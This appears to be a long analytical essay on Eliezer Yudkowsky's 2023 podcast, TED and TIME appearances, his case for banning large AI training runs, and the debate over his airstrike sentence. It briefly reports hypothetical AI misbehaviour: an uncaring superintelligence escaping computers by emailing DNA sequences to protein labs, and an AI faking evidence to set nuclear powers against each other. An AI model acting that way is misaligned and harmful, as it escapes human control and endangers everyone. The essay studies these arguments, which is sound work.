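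Hoffman asked Yudkowsky what he would do with complete control of AI research for the 2020s. Yudkowsky answered that he would shut down the large GPU clusters and put the talented researchers on an island, but he did not think governments would do anything like it. He said that anyone hoping for a political solution "has frankly not understood the technical problem". To show how remote a worldwide ban was, he asked how the world could ever reach a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia for building too large a cluster. Five weeks later he wrote about enforcing a ban by war in TIME, but in the interview he raised it as an example of something he could not see happening.

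### Whether he called the AI evil

Adams asked why the AI would automatically hate people, which he called the dumb version of the question. "It doesn't hate you", Yudkowsky broke in, and he repeated his line that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. He explained that the AI would care about something unrelated to people because its makers did not know how to make it care about people. When Hoffman suggested that a superintelligence might enslave humanity, Yudkowsky corrected him as well.

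About half an hour later, Adams asked why people could not build good AIs to fight the bad ones, and imagined a battle against "evil AIs". Yudkowsky adopted his word, answering that "the first very powerful AI is evil" and will kill everyone before anybody has learned to build a good one. He called AI evil only in this answer, and someone who had listened from the start would probably have understood the word as shorthand for dangerous.

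Someone who came across the sentence by itself would not. Bankless based the collectible's artwork on that nineteen-second passage and printed it on the sales page without the word "very". The first written transcript misattributed "It doesn't hate you" to Adams, as part of his question. By the TED conference in April, Yudkowsky was describing an "uncaring entity" and making fun of films in which robots with glowing red eyes march on humanity.

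### How far the episode spread

A copy of the YouTube page saved by September 2025 shows 294,537 views. The video had at most that many views in its first five weeks, before the TIME article, and may have had far fewer. The count excludes plays of the audio version and may include the same person more than once.

Bankless promoted the episode heavily. The hosts usually reserve their conversation after each interview for paying subscribers, but they released this one, Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), to everyone the next day, commenting that "The fate of humanity might depend on it." They also sold a collectible, an edition of 100 tokens whose ownership is publicly recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, with 10% of the proceeds going to MIRI. Yudkowsky returned to answer listeners' questions in a live Twitter session, which was also an event for the collectible.

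In that session, a listener asked why an AI would be certain to kill people. Adams asked why it would not simply leave Earth and ignore them, as people ignore most animals, a question he and Hoffman had discussed after the episode. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them. But he thought that getting it to care slightly was as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11. Adams also asked whether an AI could solve alignment for its makers, which was close to Christiano's main hope. Yudkowsky replied that an AI willing to give an honest answer would already be aligned, and that people would find its answer hard to check, and much harder than a claim about the strength of sapphire.

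The hosts also passed on the criticism that he was leading the latest of many doomsday cults. He answered with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a track record alone. If something has failed to happen on n occasions, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it will happen on the next. With nuclear weapons as the only earlier case, AI has a one in three chance of destroying the world, and with ten failed prophecies the chance is one in twelve. Yudkowsky objected that this calculation uses no information about AI or nuclear weapons. He had made the same objection to Horgan about psychoanalysing believers. It is a reasonable reply to people who dismiss the claim unheard, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

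Two LessWrong users, Andrea Miotti and one who goes by "remember", had posted a transcript of the interview by 27 February. It rendered "fission chain reaction" as a "fish-and-chain" reaction and Elon Musk as "Elon Muck". Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, found more serious faults, including several places where the text ran two speakers together. It attributed to Adams both Yudkowsky's line "It doesn't hate you" and his statement that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Bensinger posted a corrected text on 13 March, but Miotti and "remember" missed his message. They replaced their version in an edit dated "11/5/23", which could mean 11 May or 5 November. The faulty text was therefore still on LessWrong in the week of the TIME article, and a reporter looking for the interview there could easily have quoted from it.

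There is some evidence that people in business were listening. *The Overton Window widens*, a LessWrong post from March 2023, collects examples of AI risk in the media. A commenter there reported that many entrepreneurs and investors he or she knew were taking up the subject for the first time and, "since Bankless", were starting to call Yudkowsky by only his first name. They apparently liked his support for rapid progress in nearly every other technology. This is one person's impression, but entrepreneurs and investors are the people one would expect a cryptocurrency podcast to reach.

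Readers disagreed about how well Yudkowsky had explained himself. Adams had followed him well enough to be shaken, but a commenter under the *Full Transcript* complained that Yudkowsky's answers strayed into tangents and idioms that showed how much he knew without bringing opponents closer to his view. The commenter wanted something that people in the AI industry could digest.

### Fridman, Patel and TED

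Lex Fridman, a computer scientist with a popular interview podcast, released a long conversation with Yudkowsky on 30 March, the day after the TIME article. The interview gave Yudkowsky a second large audience of technically minded listeners. Two of the forum readers who later discussed his TED talk thought he had come across well in the Fridman interview.

Dwarkesh Patel's interview followed on 6 April. According to the podcast's page, it begins with nine minutes on the TIME article and includes 69 minutes on Patel's main reasons for thinking doom unlikely. The Bankless hosts had not been able to challenge Yudkowsky at such length. Patel summed up the four hours by saying he had tried to think of reasons AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky had "explained why I was wrong". *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, a forum post that used the show's earlier name, welcomed the interview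 as part of "a real media blitz tour". One commenter wished Yudkowsky had spent the time writing a complete paper, with references and open peer review.

The TED conference in Vancouver gave him six minutes. He learned on a Friday that he would be speaking and took the stage the following Tuesday, 18 April, without slides. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* shows him reducing his argument to the claims that nobody understands how modern AI works, that companies will eventually build something smarter than people, and that the first serious attempt to control it is unlikely to succeed. He used the chess comparison again and told people to search for his "List of Lethalities", the subtitle of *AGI Ruin*, for his reasons. His "wild guess" was that a superhuman AI was between zero and two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT.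 He repeated his call for an international ban on large training runs but said he did not expect it to happen.

Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) covered the talk the next day in three short points. It quoted him on unlimited retries, which is central to his argument, and mentioned that he wanted to shut AI development down, but left out his remarks on enforcement. Axios wrote that he had warned of the "imminent arrival" of superhuman machines, although he had said that nobody could calculate when they would come. But it also wrote that he considered the risk of extinction "high", which is much milder than "we are all going to die".

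The audience gave Yudkowsky a standing ovation, but his own readers were divided in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a LessWrong discussion of the video. One said Yudkowsky was the reason they worked in the field, but called him a poor speaker and feared that having him as the movement's public face would turn people against it. Another thought the audience stood because he was blunt, visibly upset and plainly not trying to impress anyone. Most people could not see the talk until the summer. A TEDx channel, one of the independent offshoots that use TED's name, posted the video early, but it did not stay up. TED published the talk officially on 11 July, as *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), twelve weeks after he gave it.

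### Whether the podcast led editors to him

No journalist or editor appears to have said publicly that they contacted Yudkowsky because of the Bankless episode. The TIME article came out 37 days after the episode, so the episode could have helped. The dates also fit a simpler explanation, that Yudkowsky was a well-known pessimist on sabbatical who accepted invitations while AI was in the news. Fridman's long interview came only a day after the TIME article, so the article probably did not prompt that invitation. The Bankless episode may have contributed to it, but Fridman moved in the same technical world as Yudkowsky and had other ways of knowing about him.

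The press did not need the podcast to discover the topic. *The Overton Window widens*, which took about an hour to compile, lists pieces from the New York Times, Vox, CNBC and other outlets, including three from TIME. The passages it quotes come from people such as Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, and none are from Yudkowsky.

The closest thing to an organiser's explanation for inviting Yudkowsky concerns his TED talk. MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* reports that Anderson, the head of TED, told the audience he had invited Yudkowsky only days before, to add a more urgent voice. Anderson had just interviewed Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether something terrible might emerge from its models. Yudkowsky's TIME article had come out nearly three weeks before the session, so Anderson could have found him through it.

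## The TIME article, how it was written and what it argued

Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article as a reply to the pause letter, and it came out on the same day. The letter warned that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive". It asked companies to pause in a way that outsiders could verify and to spend the time agreeing on safety rules with independent experts, and it asked governments to step in if the companies would not stop quickly. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures when it reported on Yudkowsky's reply, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the signatories, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

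### One day to write it

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* has a TIME time stamp of 6:01 p.m. New York time in a copy that a reader sent to a mailing list. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wrote that TIME gave him only one day because the piece would not have been topical otherwise. He was defending the wording of his sentence about airstrikes, so he had a motive for stressing the hurry, but the dates support his account, since he refers to the letter as that day's news in his opening sentence. He may well have known of the letter before its release, because he declined to sign it, which suggests that he had the chance.

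TIME's editors do not seem to have given their own account of how the article came about, so it is unclear whether they approached Yudkowsky or he approached them, and how much they changed his text.

### The argument

Yudkowsky first proposed a different threshold, the point at which AI becomes smarter than people, and he thought a laboratory could cross it without noticing. He wrote that many researchers who know the subject, himself included, expect that building such an AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He allowed that people could survive it in principle, but said this would take preparation, new scientific insights, and probably AI not made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers".

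Yudkowsky explained only briefly why the AI would kill people. Without careful preparation, he expected an AI that neither does what people want nor cares about them, and he repeated his line that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. He compared humanity fighting such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He asked readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than humans and starts out confined to computers. He wrote that the AI could get out by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins.

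AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its abilities of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making a superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could easily take half as long. Thirty years is sixty times the pause the letter asked for. He didn't explain why the history of AI should indicate how long safety research would take, so the figure is a guess, but his case against the letter depends only on the work taking much longer than six months. He added that nobody would be left to learn from a failed first attempt. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, which he thought should make any sensible person panic, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan.

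According to Yudkowsky, many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on if they quit. He wanted the rest of humanity to solve this problem for them. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the risk, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build such an AI. This had given him "a tiny flash of hope".

The article then quotes an email that Yudkowsky's partner sent him on 16 March, which she gave him permission to print. A little girl, Nina, had lost a tooth on the day GPT-4's test results came out, and his partner felt that everything was going too fast. Yudkowsky wrote that when insiders see a daughter lose her first tooth and grieve because she may not grow up, it is too late for "political chess" about a six-month moratorium.

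A LessWrong commenter who worked full-time on AI risk objected that the views in Yudkowsky's household were at the extreme end of expert opinion and that readers would think they were typical. Another replied that he had felt the same about his own daughter for two years, and guessed that most people building advanced AI would put the chance of extinction above 5%. The objection seems right even if that guess is correct, because a parent who fears a 5% chance of disaster still expects the child to grow up.

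Yudkowsky's wording becomes more certain through the article. Near the beginning he calls extinction "the most likely result", but in the closing lines he says everyone will die if people go ahead, and he offers no new evidence in between. A reporter could accurately quote either statement.

### What he asked governments to do

Apart from the enforcement passage, which comes at the end of his list, Yudkowsky proposed these measures:

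- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all large GPU clusters, the computer farms where companies train their strongest models
- a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which would fall over the years
- the tracking of every GPU sold
- immediate international agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad

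If the United States went first, he wanted it to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. He said he might exempt AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, and not on text from the internet, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

The limit on computation has to fall because training methods improve. If a new method needs half the computation to produce the same model, a fixed limit lets people build a stronger model than before. If methods became twice as efficient every year, the limit would have to halve every year to hold abilities constant. After ten years it would be about a thousandth of its original level, and it would eventually cover computers that many people own. Yudkowsky had warned in *AGI Ruin* that better algorithms would defeat any ban on hardware alone. The falling limit looks like his answer, though it also makes the ban harder to police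 each year.

The treaty he later described in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is somewhat milder. It would gather the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres and allow their use under international supervision. He still thought a ban in one country would be useless, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people everywhere. He also argued that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims and would only slightly delay the same outcome.

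### What remained of "AGI Ruin"

| Claim | *AGI Ruin*, June 2022 | TIME article, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could overpower humanity | The example of AlphaZero and a detailed plot involving microscopic machines | Comparisons with chess and history, and one sentence on proteins |
| AI would not care about people | Yudkowsky assumes readers know why | He asserts it and adds the line about atoms |
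| People get one attempt | The source of nearly all the danger | Kept |
| Time needed | A century, with unlimited retries | Thirty years or more |
| Safety learned in training will fail later | Argued at length, with the example of evolution | Absent |
| Inspecting the model will not be enough | Several arguments | A phrase about inscrutable arrays |
| Nobody has a plan | Aimed mainly at safety researchers | Aimed at OpenAI and DeepMind |
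| The way out | A "pivotal act" by the first group with an aligned AI | A ban by governments |

The article's largest omission is the premise about training, which is Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that good behaviour in a weak system proves little about a strong one. This matters because many of TIME's readers had used ChatGPT and found it polite. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that he had also left out orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and did not blame newcomers for being unconvinced. In 2022 he had referred readers who lacked those ideas to another introduction. In TIME he instead spent several paragraphs on whether AI systems might be conscious, though he said that none of the danger depends on the answer.

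A user of the Effective Altruism Forum shared *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* with four friends outside the field and reported their reactions. Two complained of missing links in the argument. One of them could not see why an AI would want anybody's atoms, and was reminded of Descartes' attempt to prove God's existence by pure reasoning. A third also struggled to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone. Yet all four wanted AI to slow down or have more safeguards. This is a tiny and friendly sample, but their answers suggest that readers could accept the case for caution without following, or believing, the technical argument.

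### How his view of policy had changed

In a chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he had not really considered a world in which humanity had "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that halted all progress in its computer industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base. But he thought Earth would never do that, and that at any plausible level of cooperation the problem was technical. In a comment under his April 2022 post, he told people who hoped for a political solution to practise on something easier first, by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. As late as February 2023 he was dismissing political solutions on Bankless.

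Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds had hardly changed, although the article looks like a reversal. On 31 March he added a note to the TIME text saying that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die". He had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that this one existed. When a LessWrong user later compared the article with his old comments, he replied that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would solve everything, and that he was still not very optimistic about it. He added, "There is just nothing else left." The user answered that the person Yudkowsky had argued with in 2022 had claimed only that serious policy work had a better than 50% chance of success.

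TIME gave much the same explanation in a later profile, saying he had stopped believing anyone could make such AI safely and so began telling people not to make it. His friends' reports of how outsiders reacted may explain the timing. A week after the article, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it would be wiser to save the public's alarm for a more dangerous model. Yudkowsky answered that people seemed able to see the problem now, and he mocked waiting for the perfect moment as a "galaxy-brained" political move.

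By 2026 he was slightly more hopeful about politicians. He said he had told the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that data centres abroad would be just as deadly, and that they later added limits on chip exports. He was "a little humbled" that his words might have had an effect.

### Headlines, picture and byline

TIME has used two headlines for the article. The one on the article itself ends in "We Need to Shut it All Down", which is close to a sentence that Yudkowsky repeats in the text. TIME's contributor page for him lists the piece as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". The article's web address contains a shortened form of this milder title, so the editors may have thought of it first. Both headlines simplify his claim without distorting it, but the milder one presents him as a critic of the letter, and readers who saw only that one would not learn how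 much more he was calling for.

The picture on the contributor page is an animation labeled an AI mushroom cloud in TIME's file name. TIME may have added it after publication. It is an odd choice because Yudkowsky predicted deaths from artificial life forms or molecular machines, and he mentioned nuclear war only in the enforcement passage, as a risk he wanted governments to accept. An illustrator may have wanted a familiar symbol of the end of the world, but a reader who saw the picture first would have been primed for those few sentences about nuclear war.

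The byline describes him as working on "aligning Artificial General Intelligence" and as widely regarded as a founder of "the field". This means alignment, but a hurried reader could take it to mean AI itself, which was several decades old when he began. Even the narrower claim has critics. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023* (2023), a discussion thread on The Motte, a forum that grew out of the same subculture as LessWrong, a former donor to MIRI called it absurd to credit him with AI safety when science fiction had covered the subject before he was born. Another user cited *R.U.R.*, the play of about 1920 that introduced the word "robot" and features a robot revolt. A third answered that the modern study of alignment grew from Yudkowsky's writings. The third user has the stronger argument, since TIME credited him with founding a field of research, not with being the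 first to worry about AI. But the editors did not mention that leading researchers in the field, such as Christiano, thought him far too confident.

### A sentence that changed

Copies of the article word one of its demands differently. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, time-stamped 23:30 on 29 March, quotes it as "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." That is about an hour and a half after TIME's time stamp if the forum's clock ran on universal time. A user of The Motte quoted the same words the next day and linked to an archived copy. Vice's news report and Transcend Media Service's reprint of 17 April, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), both have the shorter "No exceptions for governments and militaries". The longer wording therefore seems to have come first, and TIME probably shortened it soon after publication.

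Neither TIME nor Yudkowsky appears to have explained the change. An editor may have been removing a repetition, because the previous paragraph already rules out exceptions for governments and armed forces. The words "for anyone" also fitted badly with the exemption he had just considered for biology. The edit does not change what he was asking for.

A more important difference between versions is that only some include the clarifications Yudkowsky posted on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, mostly about enforcement. TIME's page had a paywall in some countries and many advertisements, so a colleague, with Yudkowsky's agreement, reposted the full text on the forums along with these notes. The April reprint omits them. People who read only the magazine therefore missed his statement in the notes that he did not expect the plan to happen.

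### How LessWrong received it

Some of the forum's users were delighted. One called the article Yudkowsky's writing at its best and reported that a very non-technical friend had sent her the link unprompted. Another saw it as an attempt to heave "a gigantic rock through the Overton window" (the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming like cranks) and could not tell whether it would help. Someone replied that Yudkowsky was simply telling the public the truth as he saw it, after years of clever strategies had failed.

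One commenter wrote that until that week the general public and world leaders had not known this debate existed. Another replied with earlier examples: press coverage of Musk's warnings in 2014, Barack Obama's 2016 conversation with Wired about superintelligence, a White House report that year that cited MIRI, and a 2021 United Nations report that mentioned existential risk. These examples show that officials had already encountered the idea, which makes it harder to credit the article with introducing it to them.

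Others wished he had not written it. One thought Yudkowsky "massively underrated" as a thinker but so widely disliked that the cause needed a different spokesperson. Another worried that the article would waste credibility, because people who already considered alignment researchers crackpots might dismiss frightening behavior from a future model.

The argument about the policy itself depended on how likely people thought extinction was. One commenter tried to work out an acceptable risk by analogy with flying. If a safe flight is worth +10, death is worth −1,000 and x is the chance of surviving, the flight is worth taking only if 10x − 1,000(1 − x) is positive, which requires x to be above about 99%. By the same values, nobody should build a superhuman AI unless the risk of extinction is below about 1%. The result depends entirely on the values assigned to a safe flight and to death, and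 other users weighed very different benefits and harms. One who estimated the risk at around 1% argued that a ban would delay treatments for ageing and so lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is already 80 million, before counting anyone not yet born.

One user raised a sharper objection, questioning what a thirty-year pause would achieve when engineers learn from feedback and would get none while powerful AI was banned. Yudkowsky's own point about learning from failure partly supports this. But his limit on computing power would leave smaller models legal, at least at first, and Christiano had argued in 2022 that researchers could learn a good deal from those.

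The article also brought in people who had never used the forum. One asked what "silly normal human beings in socks" could do, and years later someone directed them to PauseAI, a group that lobbies for a treaty. Another laid out a theory of machine consciousness and ended, "Now I am stuck, where am I going wrong? Please." A regular reviewed the theory line by line and concluded that it was wrong almost everywhere.

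The moderators, who were revising their rules at the time, posted a note under the full text. They wanted some arguments to count as reasonably settled, so that regular users did not have to repeat them for every newcomer. Visitors could discuss whether the proposed government response made sense if the risk was high. Doubts that there was any risk belonged in a separate open thread, or under the posts about Yudkowsky's podcast interviews. The moderators considered challenges to his level of confidence borderline, and advised people making them to give their own estimate and reasons. They also listed some introductory reading.

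One user feared that the forum would now treat disagreement with Yudkowsky as ignorance. Others pointed to a sceptical post that had scored well because its author had engaged with the best arguments. The rules were reasonable for a forum with fourteen years of discussion, but they were awkward here because Yudkowsky had left the basic argument out of the article. Readers who came to LessWrong to ask for it found a notice under the article asking them to go elsewhere.

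## The airstrike sentence and the dispute over its meaning

In the enforcement passage of the TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence showed "a country outside the agreement" building a GPU cluster. He wrote that they should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban. In the next paragraph he asked them to declare that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted allied nuclear countries to say that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

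### What the passage asks for

Yudkowsky wrote these demands as commands without naming who should carry them out, but he can only have meant governments, since private citizens do not make international agreements or order airstrikes. The proposed agreement did not exist in 2023 and still does not. The target is a building in a country that has not joined it. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum took "rogue" to mean a data centre run by a reckless private group or by terrorists. Another replied that unless the group was on a ship in international waters, its data centre would be inside some country's borders, and bombing it would be a serious incursion.

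The article is less clear about what has to fail before anyone attacks. The trigger is an intelligence report that a cluster is under construction, so a strike could come before anyone had trained anything on it. Yudkowsky did not mention warnings, negotiations or sanctions. His defenders usually called the airstrike a last resort, and he later said much the same, but he did not write that in the article. He also wrote of the moratorium "being violated" by a country that had never agreed to it, as if the ban would bind every country.

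Much of the later argument ran together four different claims:

| Claim | Does the TIME article make it? |
|---|---|
| Governments should back a treaty with force | Yes, by implication |
| They should be willing to attack data centres in countries outside the treaty | Yes, explicitly |
| They should accept some risk of nuclear war | Yes, explicitly |
| They should use nuclear weapons | No |

Some defenders said he was only describing how treaties work, which covers the first claim but not the second or third. The fourth is a misreading, but an understandable one, because he did not say which side would fire first in a nuclear exchange. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who thought the plan was a terrible idea, still worked out from the text alone that he probably meant threatening to bomb data centres in nuclear-armed countries. But the LessWrong user who reposted his clarifications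 thought some LessWrong members had taken him to mean nuclear strikes, probably because they had read quickly.

### The clarifications of March 2023

Yudkowsky replied to critics on Twitter over the next two days. On 30 March he answered the complaint that he had called for violence. He wrote that politics rests on force, since people who break a law go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty, he said, may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had learned from George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein to admit this. Orwell thought that governments used vague language to win support for brutal policies while hiding the harm they did. Yudkowsky said he had stated the harm his own policy could do so that honest opponents could argue it was too great.

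He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks local rules against building homes are wrong and ultimately backed by force, but he does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. He added that calling his treaty "violence" might encourage actual terrorism.

The next day he said he had meant that the allies should destroy the data centre by conventional means, even if the country that owned it threatened nuclear retaliation. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and wanted to forbid "first use of GPU farms" as well. He said that if he had wanted nuclear strikes he would have said so, "because you do not want to be vague about that sort of thing".

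Yudkowsky's account of what he meant is convincing and fits the text. His claim that the meaning was obvious to anyone who had not been lied to about it is harder to accept, because when he quoted his own sentence about the risk of nuclear exchange, he added the words "initiated by the other country" in brackets. Those words make his meaning clear, but they were not in the version TIME's readers saw.

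### Strikes on countries that never signed

Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance which threatened to bomb outsiders would be "extraordinary". He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Israel had been right to attack but denied that this was a precedent, since the strike broke international law and no treaty had approved it. The same reader knew of no treaty that allowed force against a non-member that had not attacked a member first. Another reader pointed out that countries usually enforce treaties by imposing economic sanctions or by no longer complying themselves.

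One defender asked whether a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built such weapons could expect the convention's members to leave it alone. Another added the example of Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and noted that neither it nor the strike on Iraq had led to war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the two cases are a poor guide to what Russia or North Korea would do.

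Yudkowsky's concession also weakens his appeal to lawful force. A city council's rules bind the people under its authority, but a country that has stayed out of a treaty has accepted no outside authority. Bombing that country might be wise, and the allies might announce it well in advance, but no existing law would make it lawful. Yudkowsky replied that a plan requiring every country's consent would be impossible, which explains why he wants such force but doesn't show that it would be legal.

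The critic who had correctly read the passage raised a moral version of the objection. If Uganda trained an AI to find a cure for a disease common there, the critic argued, foreign powers with which it had no treaty would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. Yudkowsky had mentioned a possible exemption for biology that might cover this case, but he had not insisted on it.

### Nuclear brinkmanship

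The same critic asked readers to imagine Xi Jinping announcing that AI is about to kill everyone and threatening to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. Washington would suspect a bluff and would expect more ultimatums if it gave in. It would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war. The critic acknowledged that Yudkowsky had proposed a coalition acting under a treaty, but thought the coalition would face the same choice if a nuclear-armed country refused to join.

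Yudkowsky gave an example on 31 March that serves as a reply. Suppose Britain, the United States and China all believe a large Russian GPU cluster could kill their entire populations. They would not let Russia finish it, even if they knew Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. The worst outcome would be for Russia to build the cluster because it expected them to back down, and for them to bomb it anyway. Yudkowsky argued that they should therefore say in advance exactly what they will do, and he blamed a lack of such clarity for both world wars.

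Both arguments can be right. If the allies are determined to strike, Russia is safer knowing it, but knowing it does not make Russia give way. The example also assumes the allies are determined, while the critic doubted that other countries would believe in that determination.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how dangerous the cluster is. If a strike would certainly remove the danger but carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, its expected death toll is 2.5% of everyone alive. The strike is then much better than doing nothing if the cluster has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but worse if the chance is 1%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point without the arithmetic, accepting that the plan made sense for someone who put the danger above 99% but calling it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%.

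Some LessWrong users thought this overstated the role of the estimate, because even a 10% chance of extinction this century would justify drastic action. One of their opponents accepted that figure for the century but put the risk from any single AI trained in the next five years below 1%. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a strike. For a strike considered by itself, the relevant risk is that from the one cluster it destroys. If the threat of strikes keeps a worldwide ban in place, the risk over the whole century is the better measure.

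Critics also argued that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would be frightened enough to cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet, and to spend trillions on alignment. They added that a hostile AI might welcome the policy, since it could fake evidence of a secret Russian cluster and let the nuclear powers destroy one another. Yudkowsky does not address this second argument in his notes. The first concerns the order in which to try different measures, and by 2026 he was saying that diplomacy should come before any strike.

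A LessWrong user also asked what supporters would say if China and Russia signed the treaty and the United States refused. An American replied that they would accept the bombing of an American data centre, even one in a populated area where many people would die. The answer is consistent, but it suggests why the passage alarmed people who did not share the premise.

### The North Korean case

Yudkowsky gave a starker example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026. In it, North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data centre that no inspector can visit. The United States and China tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. If North Korea refuses, they attack. It might then use nuclear weapons, though Yudkowsky doubts it, since "that wouldn't end well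 for them". He would accept that risk rather than let one country's threats undo an arrangement that protects everybody.

In this version, Yudkowsky fills several gaps in the TIME passage by naming the countries that would act, having them negotiate first and specifying the kind of weapon. He makes the first three claims in the table and rejects the fourth. The opponent he chose, North Korea, is also easier than Russia, because two superpowers acting together could threaten it far more credibly than they could threaten a country with thousands of warheads.

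North Korea's history also counts against the example. Yudkowsky's main evidence that a ban could work is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which he says has, without a world dictatorship, kept most countries from building them. North Korea built its bombs despite that effort, and nobody bombed its reactors to stop it. His plan therefore requires governments to take a risk over a data centre that they declined to take over a nuclear arsenal. He thinks they would take it if they came to fear superintelligence as he does, so persuading them is the larger part of the task.

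### Violence and plain speaking

In the 2026 essay Yudkowsky also developed his distinction between kinds of force. He argued that official violence in a well-run state comes from a short list of known sources, and is predictable and avoidable because citizens know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. Ordinary people, he argued, use the word "violence" for force without these properties. He allowed that a bad law can still be cruel, but said people can learn what it requires and avoid punishment.

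One commenter agreed that predictable punishment is valuable but denied that states always provide it. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because it defended established rules that the king was breaking. On that view, a coalition's strikes would be legitimate only if the coalition followed published rules, even if governments had ordered them.

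In 2023, a sympathetic writer on LessWrong defended Yudkowsky by arguing that a "call for violence" usually means a call for unlawful attacks, or for starting a war or some other imminent violent act, and that being willing to bomb a data centre under a future treaty is neither. This seems right about how the phrase is used. But as a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained, arguing over the word distracts from the fact that Yudkowsky was proposing an unprecedented use of force.

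Even friends wondered whether Yudkowsky should have written the passage. One LessWrong commenter first thought he could have asked for a law without describing its enforcement, then reconsidered because politicians often promise long prison sentences and voters seem to like it. The sympathetic writer would have left out the two most quoted sentences and accepted a less stark article.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for keeping them. Governments fail to enforce some treaties, and he wanted it clear that this one was meant to be enforced. He said critics would otherwise have mocked him for not realising that somebody would have to enforce it. He also cited a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the polite wording of British warnings for weakness, and that Saddam Hussein misread American diplomats in a similar way before invading Kuwait.

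These reasons justify diplomats being blunt with North Korea, but they justify the exact wording of an opinion article less well. He could have written that governments should destroy the data centre only if diplomacy and sanctions failed, and the warning would have been just as clear. That would not have satisfied everyone, but it would have put the most important missing condition into the sentence that people were going to quote. He had one day to write the article and may not have thought of it.

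### Sabotage and a draft treaty

In March 2025, two years after the TIME article, the idea of attacking data centres returned in a very different style. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

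They set out an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps that each side can recognise. A state first spies on its rival's AI project. It then sabotages the project, at first secretly, for example by corrupting training data, and later openly, with cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Next come "kinetic" (physical) attacks on data centres, which they thought "likely unnecessary". The last step is wider hostilities. They advised countries to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill residents.

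Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a voluntary moratorium because "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", which is close to Yudkowsky's reason for mentioning airstrikes. But their scheme needs no treaty. Any state could decide for itself that a rival's project is an unacceptable danger and disable it, which makes this the less lawful of the two proposals by Yudkowsky's own test. Yet it sounds more respectable, partly because they presented it as a description of how great powers already behave.

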